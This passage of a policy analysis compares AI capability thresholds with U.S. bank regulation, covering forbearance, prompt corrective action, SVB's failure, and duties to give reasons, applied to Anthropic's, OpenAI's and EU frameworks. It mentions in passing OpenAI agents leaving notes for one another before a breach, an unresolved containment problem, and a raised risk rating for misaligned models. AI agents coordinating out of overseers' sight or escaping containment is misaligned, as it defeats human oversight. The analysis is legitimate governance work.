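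| Changeover date in California's vetoed SB 1047 | A state agency | From 1 January 2027 | Never, because of the veto |
| Definition tied to the most advanced models, in Article 3(64) of the AI Act | Nobody has to amend it, though someone must judge which models qualify | As soon as better models appear | In force |

Article 51(3) lets the Commission move the line for everyone, in either direction, to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. It does this by delegated act, a measure the Commission can adopt under a power granted by an existing law, without a new law. The other European powers apply to one model at a time. A rebuttal can only take a model out of the stricter regime, so it deals with overinclusion. The catch-all clause can only add a model, so it deals with underinclusion. Rebuttal also uses the developer's private information well, because the developer has to produce the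 evidence but doesn't decide the case.

California's review is much weaker because it ends in a recommendation. Legislatures can move quickly if they want to, as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act before its main duties had begun. But a law that is easier to amend is also easier to weaken, and New York's amendment removed the clause on distilled models, one of the few provisions that addressed how compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time.

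A sunset date, when a provision expires unless someone renews it, puts more pressure on lawmakers. But if they can't agree on a replacement, the line disappears, so opponents of the law only need to stall. SB 1047 avoided this with a softer version, in which an agency would have set new compute figures from 2027 and the old figure would have stayed in force until it did. *Legal Considerations* points out that the agency could have changed only the compute figures, because the statute fixed the $100 million cost floor.

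The interim figure in President Biden's executive order worked in a similar way. The Commerce Department had not finished a replacement when President Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after it was issued. An agency faces few consequences for delaying the replacement of an interim line, so the line can easily outlast its usefulness.

A definition tied to the most advanced models doesn't need updating, but which models it covers over time depends on whether the comparison is fixed to one year. The AI Act covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, a model from 2026 could fall outside the definition by 2028 while remaining just as able to help someone build a weapon. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 instead compared new models with what a very large model could do in 2024, so it would have covered more models every year.

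A threshold that moves as models improve is better for dangers nobody has identified yet, since these are most likely to appear in the newest models. Known dangers are better handled with a fixed threshold, because a model doesn't become safer when a rival overtakes it. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and keeps the number of covered models small. These two aims will conflict if many developers reach the same dangerous capability.

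### Whether a line that moves is still certain

The reason for having a rule is certainty, and a rule that officials can easily change can still provide it where it matters most to a developer, for the model it is about to train. If a change applied only to training runs that began at least six months after the announcement, a developer could start a four-month run knowing that the threshold would not change before it finished. It would know less about the rules three years ahead, but it can't predict its technology that far ahead either.

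Rules that are hard to change also have drawbacks. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that left orbit before completing a full circuit, which the treaty's wording allowed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Soviets did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979. Even the US Supreme Court, which could revise its own rule about railroad crossings, took seven years to do so.

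The objection is stronger when a rule is meant to stop someone from giving in to temptation. The Commission doesn't profit from releasing a model, so its power to amend the line takes little pressure off developers, although they will certainly lobby it. A company that can amend its own threshold can loosen a restraint on itself. It could keep most of the benefit of flexibility by tightening thresholds immediately but loosening them only after a waiting period, long enough that the change couldn't help the model it is about to release. SB 53 doesn't require such a wait, and a developer could release the model before it has to publish the change.

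## Mandatory triggers and supervisory discretion in bank regulation

An AI company that can loosen its own capability thresholds has an obvious motive to do so. Bank supervisors do not own the banks they oversee, yet in the 1980s American regulators repeatedly held back from closing lenders they knew to be insolvent. In 1991 Congress removed some of their discretion by introducing prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. Two waves of bank failures have since tested it.

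### Forbearance

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in short-term deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to thirty years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and much of the industry became insolvent. Regulators could have closed the insolvent thrifts, but they cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent to 3 and allowed accounting methods that hid losses. Economists call this choice not to act against a failing institution forbearance.

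Regulators let insolvent thrifts stay open because the deposit insurance fund could not pay to close them all, and a fall in interest rates might have rescued many of them. But an insolvent lender that stays open has a strong incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. Closing it today costs the insurance fund 5 and leaves the owners with nothing. If it stays open and makes a risky investment, its assets have an even chance of rising to 110 or falling to 70. The owners keep 10 if the gamble succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The fund pays nothing or 30, an average of 15, three times the cost of closing the thrift now.

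A supervisor may also be tempted to delay, because closing the thrift makes a loss certain, while waiting gives an even chance of avoiding one. This is the same time inconsistency as in the flood plain example, since a supervisor who promised to be strict has reasons to be lenient once a bank is failing.

Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000) that the crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Forbearance caused only part of that cost, because many thrifts were already insolvent when it began.

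Politicians added to the pressure. In 1987 five senators met regulators about their treatment of Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised money for the senators' campaigns. Examiners in San Francisco wanted the government to seize it, but officials in Washington took the case away from them. Lincoln stayed open until 1989 and cost the public more than $2 billion.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 72 commercial banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem in about half the cases. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In its March 1991 account of the same work, also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly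 in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. Regulators chose which banks to treat harshly, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it does count against the idea that harsh treatment makes things worse. GAO proposed a "tripwire system", and Congress passed a version of one in December 1991.

### Five categories

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. Regulators divide it by the bank's assets in two ways. A leverage ratio includes every asset at full value. A risk-based ratio gives safe assets less weight, so government bonds may count for nothing and a business loan in full. The ratios also differ in what counts as capital. Common equity is the narrowest measure, Tier 1 adds some kinds of preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as long-term debt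 that ranks behind deposits.

The statute, in title 12 of the U.S. Code, fixes the five categories and their consequences. It leaves most of the capital thresholds to the regulators but sets a floor of 2 per cent for the lowest category. After the 2008 financial crisis, the regulators raised the Tier 1 ratios and added the common equity ratio, effective from 2015.

| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1, risk-based | Common equity, risk-based | Leverage |
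|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

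A bank must meet every ratio to be in the top two categories, and missing any one of them is enough to put it lower. The restrictions then accumulate:

- **Any bank** may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized.
- **An undercapitalized bank** generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any company that controls it must guarantee the plan. It may not grow, buy another company or open a branch until the regulator has accepted the plan.
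- **A significantly undercapitalized bank** may not pay its senior executives bonuses or raises without written permission. The regulator must also take at least one action from a list that includes forcing the bank to sell shares, limiting the interest it pays and dismissing its directors.
- **A critically undercapitalized bank** has 90 days. By then the regulator must hand it to a receiver, who takes over and winds it up, or to a conservator, who runs it.

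The regulator can take another action instead of meeting the 90-day deadline if it documents why the alternative would work better and the FDIC agrees. This exception lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes the case again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized after roughly nine months, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets four conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that they do not expect it to fail.

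Congress therefore fixed the consequences in law and let regulators set the thresholds, whereas most AI statutes so far fix a compute threshold and leave the details of the duty to developers. Congress also left regulators some discretion, but only to be stricter. A regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe condition can, after offering a hearing, treat it as if it were one category lower, except that only the 2 per cent test can make a bank critically undercapitalized.

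### One bank's year

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in assets, or $700 million after risk-weighting. It has $70 million in common equity, all of it tangible, and $10 million in other capital. Losses on business loans then reduce its capital quarter by quarter.

| End of | Losses so far | Total capital | Tier 1 | Leverage | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 0 | 11.4% | 10.0% | 7.0% | Well capitalized |
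| March | $15 million | 9.5% | 8.0% | 5.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| June | $30 million | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.1% | Undercapitalized |
| September | $45 million | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| December | $55 million | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalized |

By March the bank has lost more than a fifth of its capital, and the main effect is that it needs permission to take brokered deposits. In June its leverage ratio still looks adequate, but its total capital has fallen below 8 per cent. It files those figures at the end of July, so its plan is due in mid-September, and the regulator generally has up to 60 days to respond. By the end of that period the bank has filed its September figures and dropped another category, so the plan is out of date. It files its December figures at the end of January, and the 90 days run out at the end of April.

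The bank started losing money sixteen months before that deadline. Its trouble probably began earlier, because borrowers usually miss payments well before a bank writes off their loans.

### Ratings and findings

Supervisors also use judgment, and did so before the triggers existed. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six components, known by their initials as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall rating, which is not an average of the six. Banks rated 4 or 5 overall go on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

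When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank doesn't fix it, they can move to an informal agreement and then to a formal order with penalties. Examiners can use CAMELS to identify a badly run bank whose capital still looks healthy, but they decide what counts as badly run and whether to act.

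### How the triggers performed

Regulators seldom used the triggers before 2007, because few banks failed in those years of growth. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked all 569 banks that became undercapitalized or worse between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Only 30 were open and free of serious trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without triggering any action under the scheme.

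The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 per cent at those that had not. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These figures probably understate the triggers' benefit, because they cover only banks that failed. A bank that survived because the threat of the triggers persuaded it to raise capital in 2006 would not appear in the comparison. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital to avoid the triggers.

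The regulators also said the scheme gave state officials a procedure for closing banks "in the face of significant pressure to forbear", which mattered because the officials had rarely had to close one since the savings and loan crisis. They said the 90-day deadline raised bids for failing banks by giving buyers time to examine them.

The main weakness was that capital is a lagging measure. About 40 per cent of the 270 banks skipped the first warning category and entered the process significantly or critically undercapitalized, and nearly half failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized. GAO found several other measures that would have given one to two years' warning. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in overdue loans raised a bank's estimated chance of failing in the next year from 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. At the start of 2008, GAO's combined model gave the banks that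 later failed without triggering the process a 20 per cent chance of failing within the year, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks.

Supervisors had identified most of the failing banks as troubled, but they acted much later. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 per cent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. Half of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received their first enforcement action only in the 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22 per cent among later failures, so supervisors did learn from the first ones.

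GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would act earlier, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted to modify the scheme. GAO acknowledged that a lower threshold catches more failing banks but also forces healthy ones into expensive precautions. The regulators formed a working group and decided not to ask Congress for the change.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The next test came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed. SVB served technology start-ups, and its assets grew by 198 per cent between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money if they became nervous. On 9 March they withdrew about $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

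SVB's capital ratios had shown no sign of trouble. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) records that the parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 per cent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. The ratio left out about $15 billion in losses on bonds that SVB said it would hold until they matured. These losses were almost as large as the owners' entire stake.

The Federal Reserve (2023), SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after the bank failed. It warned that its staff had written the review in a hurry and with hindsight, but the review is unusually frank and quotes internal ratings and letters that supervisors normally keep secret.

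SVB's examiners had rated it satisfactory overall every year from 2017 to 2021, and gave its liquidity the top rating. They kept the management rating at "satisfactory" even as their letters described serious weaknesses, because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses. The bank crossed $100 billion in assets in early 2021 and came under a team that supervised large banks. That team found the problems quickly:

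- In November 2021 it issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent. It considered a lower rating for governance but decided, with Federal Reserve Board staff, that it lacked enough support so soon after the previous rating.
- In May 2022 it issued urgent findings on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022 it lowered the ratings. The new governance rating created a rebuttable presumption that supervisors would take informal enforcement action, and they began drafting an agreement.
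- In March 2023, nearly seven months later, the agreement was still a draft.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that policymakers had wanted less burden on banks and more evidence behind each criticism, although no formal policy required this. According to the review, the effect of this shift is hard to judge. Policymakers had also discouraged supervisors from applying large-bank standards before a bank reached $100 billion in assets, so SVB faced an abrupt tightening that staff called a "cliff effect".

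The downgrade triggered the rebuttable presumption, but the presumption had no deadline like the 90 days for a bank that is short of capital. Supervisors agreed that they should act, then spent months on the wording and on whether to wait for the next examination.

GAO blamed the Federal Reserve's procedures, which listed ten factors to consider before escalating a problem but gave no measurable criteria. One factor was the number of open findings, but the procedures did not specify how many would justify escalation. Federal Reserve officials replied that fixed criteria would limit examiners' ability to respond to new risks and to each bank's circumstances. GAO, citing a Bank for International Settlements report, thought that rules could set a minimum and leave room for discretion above it.

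The FDIC has since tried something close to that. It supervised Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, and took no enforcement action until the day before Signature failed, although some of its criticisms had been open since 2018. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider escalating any serious finding that a bank repeats or leaves uncorrected for a whole examination cycle, and to justify in writing a decision not to. Under that requirement, they would have had to consider escalation at Signature in 2019. But examiners still make the decision, and GAO could not say whether the requirement would have changed the outcome.

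GAO also asked Congress to add triggers based on something other than capital, such as interest rate risk or poor management. FDIC officials saw benefits but worried that the factors behind the last crisis might not matter in the next one. According to the status page for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Congress had not acted by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures in August.

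### Simple and complex measures

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) against fixing the weaknesses of capital ratios by making the ratios more refined. A dog catches a frisbee by running so as to keep it at a steady angle in its sight, without solving the equations of the frisbee's flight. Haldane and Madouros thought bank regulation had instead become more complex. The first international capital agreement, Basel I, ran to 30 pages in 1988, and Basel III ran to 616.

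They argue that a formula with many adjustable weights can fit past data closely by matching its accidents, and then predict badly. A simpler formula can do better when data is limited and the world is changing. They tested this on about 100 of the world's largest banks, using figures from the end of 2006, before the crisis. The plain leverage ratio distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the more detailed risk-based ratio did not.

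The test covers only one crisis, at a time when most countries did not enforce a leverage ratio. A measure can predict well partly because nobody has a reason to manipulate it. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, banks would have an incentive to replace safe bonds with risky loans, since both would require the same capital. A simple leverage rule would not have helped with SVB either, because its leverage ratio was about 8 per cent, well above the 5 per cent threshold. GAO's combined model did better than capital alone, but GAO could build it using data on thousands of banks and hundreds of failures.

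Complex rules also give the regulated party more to manipulate. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks after a 2007 reform let them use their own models, with supervisors' approval, to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under fixed risk weights.

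The models systematically underestimated defaults, especially at the banks with the most to gain. These banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated too favourably, which suggests that lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the models estimated. Supervisors had approved the models, so checking the method did not guarantee honest results. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones, which could not afford to build models.

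### Narrowing supervisors' discretion

American regulators have recently restricted supervisors' judgment in a different way. According to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026), in April 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, barred their examiners from considering risks to a bank's reputation. In May, federal regulators jointly proposed changes to the CAMELS bank rating system. According to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026), the management rating would lose its special weight in the overall rating, and ratings would focus more on "material financial risks" than on policies, procedures and paperwork. In American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*, a supporter of the changes says that management has had too much weight.

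The largest change came in August, when the OCC and FDIC defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main ground for enforcement orders. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence, and it must either have materially harmed the bank or be likely to cause material harm or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The definition took effect on 2 November. Some courts had used a looser test from 1966, under which the "possible consequences" had to include abnormal risk or loss. The same rule sets a standard for matters requiring attention. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

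The agencies set out the arguments in the Federal Register (2026). Supporters said that many findings did not concern financial risk and took up more and more of bank employees' time. They also said that examiners had in effect been making policy in private, one bank at a time, and that a written standard would make appeals easier. Opponents replied that examiners would be slower to raise problems, that regulations had failed to keep up with banks' new products before 2008, and that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this last point did not match their experience, and that examiners could still make suggestions.

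Both sides can cite SVB as evidence. The agencies use it to argue for concentrating on material financial risks, and the bank's 31 open supervisory findings give them some support. Thirteen concerned computer systems or data, six concerned liquidity, and only one, opened in November 2022, directly addressed interest rate risk. But supervisors were right about liquidity, and they had made those six findings more than a year before the run. They failed to follow up partly because they felt they needed more proof, and the new definition raises the amount of proof required for an enforcement order.

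The 1991 act and the 2026 rule both limit discretion, but the act's prompt corrective action provisions stop regulators from being too lenient with banks that are short of capital, while the rule's new definition stops them from being too strict with banks that aren't yet in financial trouble. The definition is still a standard and doesn't offer the certainty of a ratio, because examiners have to judge what is "likely" and "material".

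### Applying this to AI

Banks and frontier AI developers differ on most of the features that make mandatory triggers work.

| Question | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| How well can anyone measure the quantity? | Capital has a legal definition in money, though it depends on how a bank values its assets | Compute is countable, but dangerous ability has no agreed unit, and models outgrow the tests |
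| How often? | Every quarter, with examinations as well | Mostly around releases, or at intervals the developer chooses |
| Who measures? | The bank, with examiners who have a legal right to see its books | Mostly the developer, with outside testers it has agreed to admit |
| Can an authority take over? | Yes, through a receiver or conservator | Not in this way. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing |
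| Is there an early trigger? | Watch lists and ratings warn supervisors but do not compel them to act | Some companies set alert scores, which they can change |

Capital ratios are the part of bank regulation that transfers worst to AI. Capital protects a bank as well as measuring its health, so a bank that holds extra capital to stay above a threshold is safer. Trimming a model's compute to stay under a threshold does not have that effect. Regulators could also check the bank ratios against hundreds of failures, whereas AI thresholds have no comparable record. Haldane and Madouros's reasoning favours simple AI thresholds when data are this scarce, but nobody can yet show that a particular simple measure predicts harm.

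Rapid change makes thresholds harder to apply. A bank's capital ratio can fall through several categories in a year, and AI developers can release several models in that time, each with new abilities. A model may pass both an early warning level and the serious level between two rounds of tests, just as 40 per cent of the failed banks GAO studied skipped the first category.

The German evidence on banks' own models bears directly on AI companies, which choose and score many of their own tests. Behn and colleagues could show that the banks underestimated risk because they could compare the banks' estimates with later defaults. If a developer underestimates how much its model would help someone make a weapon, nobody may discover the error until someone uses such a weapon. Outside assessors working inside AI companies, as examiners do at the largest banks, could check the tests, though the German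 banks underestimated risk even with models that supervisors had approved.

The 90-day closure rule has no good equivalent for AI. The FDIC can often close a bank on a Friday and reopen it on Monday under a new owner, with insured depositors losing nothing. This makes mandatory closure tolerable, so banks and politicians can believe that regulators will carry it out. Selling a dangerous model to a healthier company would leave the model just as dangerous. A halt to training also has no fixed end, and it helps rivals. But customers can switch to another model more easily than depositors can cope with a frozen account, so a delayed release should be easier to enforce than a halt.

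The procedure around the deadline transfers much better to AI thresholds because it doesn't depend on measuring capital. A regulator that wants an exception needs a second agency's agreement and written reasons, and the exception expires. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI could still have chosen a partial pause for Astra in August 2026, but an outside body would have had to agree, and the permission would have lapsed on a known date.

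An early trigger could also work without a measure of capability. The FDIC's 2023 procedure depends only on how long a problem has gone uncorrected. If staff left a containment problem unresolved for a set number of days, an AI company could require a senior official to decide in writing whether work may continue. OpenAI's staff first noticed agents leaving notes for one another weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and a short deadline would have brought the matter to someone with the power to stop the tests. Staff could evade such a rule by not recording problems or by marking them as solved too soon, so somebody would need to check the log.

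Prompt corrective action also binds the regulator, but AI has few regulators with the power to delay enforcement. The company usually decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, roughly as if a thrift could decide when it should be closed. Giving that decision to a government agency would reduce the conflict of interest, but the agency would still be tempted to wait. Some officials told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get help or extra time. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a government that depended on one of them for its own work would have similar reasons to give it more time.

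## Duties to give reasons for a threshold decision

An American regulator that wants more time for a failing bank has to document why waiting would work better than closing it. This is a reason-giving duty, an obligation to publish or file the grounds for a decision so that others can check them. The regulator may still choose either course, but only if it can defend the choice in writing with facts and arguments.

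Written reasons also restrict later decisions. Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one makes a commitment about similar cases. Suppose a company clears a model because novices who used it planned a biological attack no better than novices with a search engine. If novices do much better with the next model, the company can't clear it for the same reason. It has to find another reason or accept that the model has crossed the threshold.

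### Chenery and the reasons given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court set out the basic principle that courts should judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing the company's reorganization plan. The Commission found no fraud but refused to let those shares convert on the same terms as everyone else's, saying that it was applying principles the courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Court could find no such principle. The Commission's own statute might have supported the same order, but the Court would not uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it.

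The Commission then reissued the order, justifying it by its experience with reorganizations under the statute. The Court upheld the order in 1947. The majority also held that an agency may develop policy through individual cases without first writing a general rule.

The principle is often more than a formality, although the managers lost either way. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), a study of federal appeals, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of the cases that courts sent back to agencies.

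If the principle applied to AI thresholds, a company that cleared a model for one reason could not defend that decision with a different reason after the first had failed. It could make a new decision for the better reason, but it would have to say that the decision was new, and outsiders would learn that the original argument had been wrong.

### The State Farm test

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) withdrew the order. The agency had learned that carmakers planned to fit about 99 per cent of cars with automatic belts that drivers could detach, and it no longer expected the order to bring much benefit. Insurance companies sued over the withdrawal.

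In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. The agency could have required airbags if detachable belts were the problem, but it had not discussed that option. In court, lawyers offered reasons for rejecting airbags, but the justices, citing *Chenery*, would not consider reasons the agency itself had not given. The Court did not order the agency to require airbags. The following year the government issued a new rule, which phased in automatic protection unless enough states made drivers wear seat belts.

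The Court listed four grounds for finding a decision arbitrary:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
4. The decision is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. This is a good decision to test this way because METR published a detailed review of the argument. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom, it said, thought the model could soon do a junior researcher's whole job.

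On the first ground, Anthropic's policy made the question depend on what the model could do, so the cost of complying and the pace of rivals should not have counted. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic weighed either, but a company can leave out its real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because internal records showed it was contrived. A reviewer who sees only the finished argument has little chance of detecting a contrived reason.

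The second ground is a closer call. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing the researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had treated ruling out full automation as enough to call the risk low. But it had also tracked the pace of its model improvements for signs of acceleration, so it had not "entirely" ignored the problem.

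Anthropic would probably fail on the third ground. Five of the 16 survey respondents first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic on reflection, but one of them never directly answered the question. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40 per cent chance had to tick the same box as someone who saw none. Staff could also see from the title and wording that the survey was meant to rule the threshold in or out, and the wording referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

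Anthropic's decision would survive the fourth ground, since METR agreed with its conclusion. But METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic's original report relied on neither. Under *Chenery*, a court could not use this evidence to uphold the decision, and would probably send it back for a better explanation even though the conclusion was right.

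METR separated the two questions in much the same way. It published one review of the argument as Anthropic first made it and another that took account of expected corrections, and it recommended the original to readers. Unlike a court, METR could not send a decision back for reconsideration.

### Comply or explain

Companies listed in London have had a lighter duty since the Cadbury committee's report on corporate governance in 1992. A code sets out good practice, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, and a company must either follow it or explain publicly why it has not. The explanation does not need a regulator's approval. Shareholders who find it unconvincing can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

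Many explanations given under a duty to explain tell readers little. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. It found that more of them followed the UK's governance code over time, but those that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative reasons. The European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance cited a study of several countries that found inadequate explanations in more than 60 per cent of cases.

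The flexibility still had some value. In a companion paper, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with good reasons for departing from the code performed very well, better than those that complied with everything. A rigid rule would have forced those companies into arrangements that did not suit them. But a stock phrase satisfies the duty just as a good reason does, unless somebody takes the time to tell them apart.

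A drafter can make it harder to give boilerplate reasons by specifying what kind of explanation is acceptable. For biology, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) presumes that a model has reached the relevant level if its benchmark results resemble those of three models whose developers had already taken precautions, unless new evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people, shows otherwise. A company that wanted to depart from the presumption would need such evidence, which is much harder to produce than a written justification.

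### Who reads the reasons, and who can reject them

Anthropic's policy commits it to giving more detailed reasons than any other developer's policy does, in documents called Risk Reports. Anthropic has to explain how it chose the dangers it assessed, present its evidence about each model, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk, discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead.

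Each report must also review changes to safeguards since the last one and any safety goals Anthropic missed. In August 2026 Anthropic used its report to disclose the eleven-month gap in its filters. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. Publishing these reports makes it somewhat harder for a company that assesses itself to ignore its earlier assessments.

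The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the reasoning. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust join them only when marginal risk plays a major role. Outside review is required only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model over the AI research threshold. The test for redaction, which is better than most, is whether someone reading only the public version could meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can each decide that such a reader could not.

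In April 2026, with version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of any Risk Report, and approve the reviewers. The approval power matters because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report appeared, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR reviewed parts of it anyway.

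Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market, with a short extension for those acting in good faith. They must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins they used, and explain how they made the decision and whether outsiders had any input. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is an unusual requirement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers whether or not they signed the code. The public may see only a summary of the report, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission does not appear to have publicly rejected any model report.

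California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish transparency reports for new models, which must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts these reports must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company may face penalties for breaking its own framework, but no official is responsible for rejecting an assessment that is honest but badly argued.

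SB 53 also covers risks that a report published at a model's release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. The law requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

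| Duty | Who reads the reasons | Who can reject them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Board, Trust and at least 200 staff in full, the public in part | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the Board and Trust | Every three to six months, often after a release |
| EU model report | The AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary | The Commission, which can demand evidence, require restrictions and impose fines | By the time the model reaches the market, then in updates |
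| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Nobody, if the statements are honest | By the time of release |
| SB 53 summary of internal risks | The Office of Emergency Services | Nobody | Every three months or on another stated schedule |

In a Carnegie study published a year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues defend this light touch as "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. On this view, the law mainly produces evidence for future policy. But Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

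Few people are qualified to do the checking. Of the study's thirteen writers, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another works at an organisation that assesses OpenAI, and a third has joined Anthropic. Checking is harder for the public, since Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages. Most people probably learned of METR's verdict on it from coverage such as AP (2026), which reported the doubled pace of development.

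### What outside reviewers disputed

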